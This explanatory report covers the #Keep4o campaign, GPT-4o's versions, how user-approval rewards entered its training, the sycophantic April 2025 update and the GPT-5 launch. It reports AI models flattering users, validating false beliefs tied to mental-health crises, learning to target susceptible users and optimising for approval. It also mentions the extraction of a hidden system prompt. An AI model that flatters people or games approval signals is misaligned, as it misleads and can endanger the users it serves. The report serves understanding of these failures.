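# User campaigns to keep GPT-4o after the launch of GPT-5

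## What was GPT-4o, and how do users' reactions enter a model's training?

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and used for more than a year as the default model of its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, many of them attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The protest became known by its hashtag, #Keep4o. In February 2026, OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT, despite a larger campaign to keep it.

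The campaigners wanted one particular model back, but the name GPT-4o covered more than one. Their wishes could also affect future models, because companies train chatbots partly on what users like.

### The model and its versions

OpenAI announced GPT‑4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single neural network handled text, images and sound. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had chained three models, and the one that composed the answer never received the speaker's tone of voice. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), GPT‑4o could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. At first, though, the public got only text and images. OpenAI made the model available to free users and gave subscribers higher message limits.

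In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the #Keep4o campaign, Wu (2026) counted 451 days from GPT-4o's release until GPT-5 replaced it as the default, and 641 days from its release until its retirement in February 2026. When Wu was writing in August 2026, GPT-4o had been the default for longer than any other model except the original ChatGPT model.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times between August 2024 and April 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August update that users "tend to prefer", although the company said it could not specify how the answers differed. An update in November made the model's writing more natural. The January update gave it more recent knowledge and increased its use of emoji, and OpenAI described the March version as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. In April OpenAI released another update and withdrew it within days because it had made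 the model too agreeable. All of these versions appeared under the same name in the model picker, the ChatGPT menu where users choose a model, so people who grew to like GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 had used a different version from those who grew to like it the following spring.

Software developers can use OpenAI's models through the API, a paid interface that connects a model to their own programs. They can choose a snapshot, a dated version that does not change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers lists snapshots from May, August and November 2024. Another API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time, according to OpenAI's documentation, so its behaviour changed when the app's did.

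In March 2025 OpenAI planned to release that month's version of GPT-4o as a dated snapshot. As of August 2026 it had not done so, Wu found, and it had closed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed snapshot therefore dates from November 2024. For users who want "the same" GPT-4o back, this means OpenAI offers no dated copy of the version they were using in ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived.

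OpenAI also set separate retirement schedules for ChatGPT and the API. The removal in August 2025 affected only ChatGPT, as the programmer Willison (2025) noted. The retirement that OpenAI (2026) announced for 13 February also left the API unchanged. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (chatbots configured for a particular purpose) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI has since set 14 January 2027 as the API shutdown date for the August and November 2024 snapshots. Retirement ends access through a given service, but the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, may still exist.

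### From example answers to rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a strong base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Post-training teaches the model to answer the question and stop. Much of what users think of as a chatbot's personality also comes from post-training, and Lambert describes the part that uses human preferences as largely a matter of style.

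OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. Developers first collect a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and train the base model to produce similar text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores each one and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

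Where does the score come from? OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, and listed the sort of thing they have to capture: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published document on how models should behave), and whether users like them. Each signal yields a number, and the developers decide how heavily each number counts. In its simplest form the total is a weighted sum:

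R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + w₃·r₃ + …

Here R is the total reward for an answer, each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight of that signal. OpenAI's account gives no formula or weights for GPT-4o, so this is a sketch of the principle. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, uses a reward of the same form. That reward is a general score for helpfulness plus a weighted sum of narrower scores. Most of the narrower scores are another language model's estimates of the probability that an answer has some trait, such as a short apology or a judgmental tone.

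The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and training rewards accuracy and user approval. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.5, the candid answer totals 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so training pushes the model towards candour. If the weight on approval rises to 1, the totals become 1.3 and 1.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the answers and the users' tastes haven't changed.

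### Learning a score from choices

Some training signals are easy to compute, such as whether a sum is right. But nobody can write a rule for whether people will like an answer, so developers usually collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. They use many of these picks to train a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for any prompt and answer.

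The link between picks and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If a = 2 and b = 1, then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when A scores three points higher. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

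Training fits the scores to people's choices. For each recorded choice, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over all the comparisons as small as it can. If people chose A over B 73 times out of 100, a well-fitted model scores A about one point higher than B.

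The reward model can then score answers that no person has compared. This makes the method useful because a limited number of human choices can provide a signal for an unlimited number of answers. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences and treats the reward model as a proxy for what developers really want.

It is a fairly crude stand-in, because a pick shows which answer somebody preferred but not why. Choosing an answer because it is truer looks the same in the data as choosing it because it is more flattering. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some of the people ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A reward model trained on such rankings gives replies with that number higher scores, whatever country the user is in.

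The basic formula also doesn't account for how strongly a person prefers an answer. A choice counts the same whether it comes from someone who clicked with little thought or from someone who talks to the chatbot every night. If 27 people in 100 strongly prefer answer B, their choices narrow the gap between the scores, but A still scores higher and reinforcement learning still favours it. A small group of devoted users is therefore at a disadvantage in this kind of data, unless the developers collect its choices separately or give them extra weight.

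### The reactions that OpenAI collects

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI named three kinds of reaction from ChatGPT users: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns in how people use a given version of the product. It looks at all three in A/B tests, in which it gives different users different versions and compares their behaviour in aggregate.

Users' reactions can enter training at different points, most directly through the reward. OpenAI disclosed that the withdrawn April 2025 update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so in that case users' ratings affected the model's weights. Side-by-side choices would suit a Bradley-Terry reward model because they are already pairwise, but OpenAI mentioned them only as a measure in its tests and did not indicate whether it also trains on them.

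A/B tests come later, once a candidate model is finished. After its own evaluations and safety checks, OpenAI gives the candidate to a small number of users and considers their reactions when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI released the August 2024 update on this sort of evidence, a mixture of experiment results and what it called "qualitative feedback". Users' clicks in such a test help OpenAI decide which candidate everybody else gets, but they don't change the candidate's weights. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, so users' reactions could have influenced the model this way several times.

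User reactions can also influence training less directly, through staff judgment. In its note on the August 2024 update, OpenAI wrote that its team was constantly adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods, guided in part by user feedback. OpenAI does not list petitions, angry posts or cancelled subscriptions among the reactions it says it measures in its tests. They are still preference signals in the broad sense, meaning any trace of what users like that a developer can act on. If they affect training, they do so through the people who choose the data, the signals and their weights.

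### Warmth, sycophancy and attachment

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether they liked it because it was kind, because it told them what they wanted to hear, or because it might have come from a chatbot they had grown fond of. Arguments about GPT-4o often don't distinguish between these reasons.

Warmth is a friendly, empathetic manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that sacrifice truth or the user's own interest. For example, someone who has just lost a job might ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot can respond warmly by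 sympathizing about the job loss while still explaining that the figures don't support the investment. Approving the plan anyway would be sycophantic, even in a dry tone.

The two are separate in principle but hard to keep apart in training. Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to preserve their content, and trained five models on the result, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. On questions with checkable answers, the warm versions were wrong more often than the originals, by about 7 percentage points on average. When the user added a mistaken belief to the question, the warm training raised errors by 11 points. The team also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and their error rates mostly held steady or fell, which suggests that the warmth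 caused the errors, rather than the extra training. The experiment used only example answers, so it doesn't show what happens when the push towards warmth comes from users' ratings.

Attachment is a user's emotional bond with a particular model or persona, strong enough that its loss feels personal. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, an analysis of #Keep4o posts, Lai (2026) distinguishes attachment from what Lai calls instrumental dependency, in which someone has built a working routine around how one model behaves and loses the routine along with the model. A person can experience both. Attachment does not prove that a model was sycophantic, because people may bond with a chatbot over its humour, its patience or months of conversation.

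Users had grieved over changed chatbots before 2025. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), and after another companion app, Soulmate, closed in September 2023, some held digital funerals. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, questioned 58 Soulmate users around the time of the closure. She found that most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, and that most tried to save their companion's persona and recreate it on another service. Both apps existed to provide companionship, whereas GPT-4o was one model in a general-purpose product that continued without it.

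## Did training on user approval make GPT-4o so agreeable?

Training on user approval made GPT-4o more agreeable. The best evidence comes from an update that OpenAI trained with more weight on users' ratings, released in April 2025, and withdrew in less than a week. It is much less certain whether the same training also made people attached to the model. The withdrawn version was not available long enough to account for bonds that people formed over months.

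### The version that employees called HH

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its account of that spring, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In early 2023, the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was controversial at first because colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

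For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and compared these in A/B tests. A version that employees called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users too lavishly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

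Accounts differ on how specific the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote in May that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If they are right, the company overruled a warning about the same fault it later had to fix. In both accounts, the deciding factor was that users in the tests had liked the model.

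After HH reached everyone, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, to limit the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began moving users back to the late March version, which employees called GG. The switch took about 24 hours.

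Users' reactions helped to produce the fault and also exposed it. The users who complained in public may have disagreed with those in the test because praise can please someone the first time and grate by the tenth. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the rollback, gave a similar explanation, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The people who complained may also have been unlike the average person in the test. Their complaints carried more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A post about the soggy cereal cafe, for example, includes the bad answer and makes it obvious what is wrong with it.

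### How the thumbs reward could tip the balance

OpenAI's second post, on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. The update had combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not explain what the primary signal measures.

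An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose training uses only two signals, the primary one and the thumbs ratings, and their weights add up to 1. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the share of the weight that goes to thumbs, the totals are:

candid: (1 − w) × 1.0 + w × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5w

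flattering: (1 − w) × 0.4 + w × 0.9 = 0.4 + 0.5w

The candid answer leads by 0.6 − w, so the flattering answer wins once thumbs ratings have more than 0.6 of the total weight.

| Share of weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.825 | 0.575 |
| 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.750 |

Suppose that two engineers each propose a change that moves 0.35 of the weight from the primary signal to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each tests the change alone and finds that the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one. When OpenAI combines the two changes, the ratings carry 0.70 of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher. This can happen in practice because OpenAI often tests many small adjustments independently and then merges them into one model. It evaluates the merged model before launch, but in April its evaluations included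 no specific test for sycophancy.

A lead of 0.1 sounds too small to change a chatbot's character. It can be enough, because training amplifies small differences in reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how. They start from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which the developer wants high rewards but doesn't want the model to move too far from where it began. The ideal result of such training is

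new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Take the two invented answers and suppose that the model was equally likely to give either before training. With β at 10 and the thumbs share at 0.35, the trained model gives the flattering answer about 8% of the time. With the share at 0.70, it gives that answer about 73% of the time, and if β rises to 30 the figure is 95%. The same procedure that suppressed flattery under one set of weights promotes it under another.

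Real models can give far more than two answers, so Shapira and colleagues derived a general condition. Light training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. Heavier training can have the same effect even when correcting answers earn more on average, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. If a model almost never agreed with a given false belief to begin with, training has very little agreement to amplify. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

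The bias that this training amplifies comes from the people who give the feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined what went into HH found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback.

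OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it collected feedback, though this would still measure what users like.

### Other sources of flattery

Neither post compares HH with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward. That comparison would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than from other possible causes.

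The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's hidden instructions, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, also said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law. The prompt probably made the problem worse. But OpenAI replaced it on the Sunday night and still withdrew the model afterward, which suggests that the new prompt had not solved the problem.

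Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. Willison had also been suspicious of the feature. Memory could also affect which users get flattered, because it gives a chatbot information about them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a paper on training chatbots for empathy, cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on user feedback taught a model to target susceptible users when it had information about their traits. OpenAI didn't report in its posts whether GPT-4o treated some users differently in this way.

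A more basic objection is that chatbots may be sycophantic before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested published copies of three small open models from each stage of training. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the advice test, OLMo 3 scored 53% after pre-training, 84% after training on example answers, and 88% after preference training.

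Yang and colleagues concluded that the developers who choose the training data may be more responsible than the users, whose preferences usually get the blame. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on warmth is consistent with this, since their warm rewrites raised error rates without any reward from users. The problem also predates GPT-4o. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in tests, five earlier assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta changed their feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics to suit users' stated preferences.

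These results are compatible with OpenAI's account of April. Yang and colleagues asked where most of a model's sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was noticeably more sycophantic than the version from a month earlier. Both versions presumably already had a good deal of sycophancy from earlier stages of training. Later training could have added a few points to that, or much more if the thumbs reward was heavily weighted. The three open models also weren't trained on ratings from ChatGPT's users. Still, the finding means that removing the thumbs reward would not have made GPT-4o free of flattery.

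### The version that stayed

After a few days, OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the March version, which again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and it was more balanced than HH. But Altman admitted after the rollback that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was among them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

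The new thumbs reward arrived with HH, so it cannot explain GG. Willison was surprised to read that OpenAI had apparently only just begun to use its thumbs data in this way, after collecting it for years. But the company had been training GPT-4o on user approval for longer than its May post suggests, using another kind of approval. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift away from professional evaluations of the chatbot's answers and towards user feedback had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic and had significantly raised the number of daily users.

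The main source of approval data was users' choices between side-by-side responses, which OpenAI had described only as a test measure. People involved in the training told the Journal that the company also trained on these choices, and that ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way scored little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked the model so much that engineers kept using the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

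This reporting relies on unnamed insiders and doesn't measure how agreeable the model was before and after. Still, it makes the explanation fit the timing much better. GPT-4o had been learning from approval before April, the March version was already too flattering by Altman's account, and the thumbs reward then made the next version more flattering than users would tolerate.

Through the spring and summer, ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and some families later sued. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had begun to receive strange emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody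 ever had. GG came out late that month, so an earlier version may have prompted some of those emails.

### Emotional use before the spring updates

OpenAI had seen people become attached to its models before. In 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, staff argued over whether to allow companion apps to use it, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. OpenAI first studied how ChatGPT affected its own users' emotional well-being after introducing a more human-sounding voice mode in 2024. Outside testers had told the voice "I'll miss you" when their work ended.

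*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported on research that OpenAI carried out with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 2024, before either GG or HH existed. The research covered ordinary users of the voice mode and compared a random sample with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as pet names, affection or requests for support, so that no person had to read them. The team also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses.

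Most people showed little sign of attachment, and only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Most of the signs were rare or absent among most power users, appearing in less than 1% of their conversations, but a small number of power users showed them in more than half. The survey also found that both groups were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and that power users were slightly more distressed by them.

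The other half of the project was a trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or whatever conversations they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

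Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. (For dependence and compulsive use, the starting score came from the end of the first week.) Fang and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the Times reported that voice made no difference. Those advantages faded with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users of text.

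People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything they liked, but they were also less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, practical, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence, so people can apparently come to depend on a chatbot without confiding in it.

None of this shows that heavy use causes dependence. The researchers assigned each person's voice and topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and people who were already becoming lonely may have talked for longer. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have been seasonal. Some ordinary users grew more emotional in their conversations over three months of observation, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives had caused the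 change.

The more important limitation for the question of approval training is that the trial did not vary how sycophantic the model was. All the participants used GPT-4o as it was that autumn, with different instructions for the voices. The results still show that a small group of people had emotionally charged relationships with ChatGPT before the updates that Altman called too sycophantic. Those updates may have deepened such relationships or created more of them.

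### From agreeableness to attachment

The closest thing to an experiment on approval training and attachment is OpenAI's A/B test. People who received HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily than people who received other versions, so something about HH drew them back. But HH differed from the other versions in several ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of approval training. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a fair reading of some visits, but people return for many reasons, and the measure doesn't distinguish someone who opens ChatGPT every morning to fix a spreadsheet from someone who opens it for company.

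Flattery plausibly contributed to the attachment. People tend to like those who approve of them, and a model that learns from millions of choices a day should get good at being liked. But attached users had other reasons to value GPT-4o. One user whom Willison quoted relied on it for creative collaboration, roleplay and long conversations full of context, as well as for "emotional nuance". OpenAI later said it had restored the model partly because some users needed more time to move their creative work elsewhere. Memory also let ChatGPT refer to what a person had told it before, some people had talked to it aloud, and many had used it for a long time. Any of these could produce a bond without flattery.

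To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model that differ only in the weight on user approval, assign them to users at random and follow those users for months. It has the means to do this, but running the trial as an ordinary A/B test would break a principle that its own researchers set out. Phang and colleagues wrote that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to take part.

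## What happened in the week after GPT-5 was launched?

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, and most ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o as the new model reached their accounts. By the following Tuesday, every paying customer could select GPT-4o again, but free users could not. OpenAI had promised plenty of notice before any future removal, but had not committed to keeping the model.

### One model for everyone

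When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI made it the default for everyone who signed in to ChatGPT (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). OpenAI's release note for that day listed eight older models for retirement, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. The list is no longer in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, but devicebase (2025), a site that tracks software updates, has a copy.

ChatGPT also switched to GPT-5 when users reopened chats they had begun with GPT-4o, including chats with months of earlier messages. Voice mode still ran on GPT-4o.

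OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 gradually, but ordinary consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received it. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was "no deprecation period at all".

Customers on more expensive plans could keep using the older models for a time. OpenAI Academy's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a guide for people who use ChatGPT at work, stated that Team customers had 60 days of access and explained how Enterprise administrators could switch the models back on. VentureBeat reported on launch day that subscribers to Pro, at $200 a month, also had 60 days. The sudden loss therefore affected free users and subscribers to Plus, the $20 plan.

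Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the purpose was simplicity. Heath reported in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and that the vast majority only ever used the default model. Turley said average users found it overwhelming to work out which model suited which question, and had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to choose for them. "They're coming for a product, not a set of models," he said. Willison also thought the old model menu was notoriously bad. Many people had stayed with GPT-4o and missed a year of progress in other models, so an automatic choice could be an improvement for them.

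Some users suspected that OpenAI had removed its older models to cut costs. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described complaints that ChatGPT now sent people's questions to cheaper, less capable models. Turley said the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing". According to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025), Altman told reporters that week that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Retiring old models would presumably have freed some capacity, but that doesn't show that cost drove the decision.

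### The broken switcher

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covered several models. A fast one answered most questions, and a slower one, GPT-5 thinking, reasoned through harder problems before answering. A router, which Altman called the autoswitcher, chose between them. OpenAI designed it to choose based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard. The company also kept training the router on user behavior, including when people switched models by hand and which responses they preferred.

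The switcher broke on launch day. In a post on X that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that it was "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. He promised that GPT-5 would seem smarter from 8 August, and that OpenAI would adjust how the switcher chose models and show users more clearly which model was answering.

Altman did not explain what happened to people's messages during the failure. If hard questions went to the fast model, that would account for some of the basic errors that users posted. VentureBeat collected several of these errors. The data scientist Colin Fraser shared screenshots in which GPT-5 answered incorrectly when asked whether 8.888… equals 9, and another user showed it failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, for which the correct answer is 0.79.

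The fault makes the first day's complaints hard to interpret. Someone who wrote on 7 August that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o may have been using a broken version. Altman's explanation was also convenient for OpenAI, since it attributed the bad impression to a temporary failure. He gave no figure for how many messages the failure affected.

OpenAI had changed GPT-5's tone on purpose, so the switcher problem is a poor explanation for complaints that the model was cold. In its launch post, the company described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and said that it used fewer unnecessary emojis. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. On 15 August, a week after Altman said the switcher problem was over, the company began making GPT-5's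 default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved and professional.

### The promise on Reddit

On Friday 8 August, Altman and several colleagues answered questions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for the chatbot's users. They had come to discuss GPT-5, but the most frequent theme was GPT-4o. One user wrote that "GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an evocative image and replied that OpenAI was "working on something now", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Another user asked the company to keep both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because each had its own personality and creative rhythm.

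Altman's commitment became firmer during the day. In *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout*, Bort (2025) reported that he posted a list of fixes to the thread, writing that OpenAI was only "looking into" letting Plus users keep GPT-4o and was gathering data on the tradeoffs. In a nearly identical list on X, he changed that line to a promise: "We will let Plus users choose to continue to use 4o." At about noon in California, he also told Reddit users that OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

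Roughly a day after the launch, OpenAI had agreed to restore GPT-4o to the paying customers who had lost it, but had not agreed to keep it for any particular length of time. How long it stayed would depend partly on how many people used it, and Altman did not specify how many would be enough. Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* reports that he set a similar condition for GPT-4.1, which would return only if there was "enough demand" from Plus subscribers.

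### How GPT-4o came back

BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the Plus plan over the weekend. But the model appeared in the menu only after users found and turned on a setting called "Show legacy models".

Some users still couldn't get GPT-4o back. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, posted on OpenAI's forum, Dana (2025) wrote that the setting to enable it appeared for some accounts on 8 and 9 August, but that many Plus users, including those in the Czech Republic, never saw it. According to Dana, GPT-4o disappeared again on the 9th even for people who had managed to enable it. Dana also wrote that OpenAI's customer support had confirmed in writing on 22 June that no existing models would be removed after GPT-5 arrived. This is one customer's account, but a staggered rollout would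 explain why some people were celebrating the model's return while others were still demanding it.

On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model picker for all paying customers, who no longer had to change a setting to see it. It also added a "Show additional models" toggle for o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and a smaller reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-4.5 remained exclusive to Pro because it needed so many of OpenAI's scarce chips. Customers could also choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT-5, so they no longer had to depend on the switcher.

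| Plan | When GPT-5 arrived | From 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No older models | No older models |
| Plus | No older models at first; GPT-4o behind a setting for some users from 8 August | GPT-4o in the picker |
| Pro | Older models for 60 days | GPT-4o in the picker, and access to GPT-4.5 |
| Team | Older models for 60 days | GPT-4o in the picker |
| Enterprise | Older models if an administrator enabled them | GPT-4o in the picker |

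When GPT-4o returned, GPT-5 remained ChatGPT's default model, and paying customers who wanted GPT-4o had to select it. Altman's wording caused some confusion about this. He wrote that GPT-4o was back in the picker "for all paid users by default", meaning that the menu would list it automatically. VentureBeat described it as "a default option", and some later accounts incorrectly say that GPT-4o became the default model again.

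The reversal did not restore GPT-4o for free users. To use it, they had to subscribe to Plus for $20 a month or go through the API, where it had remained available.

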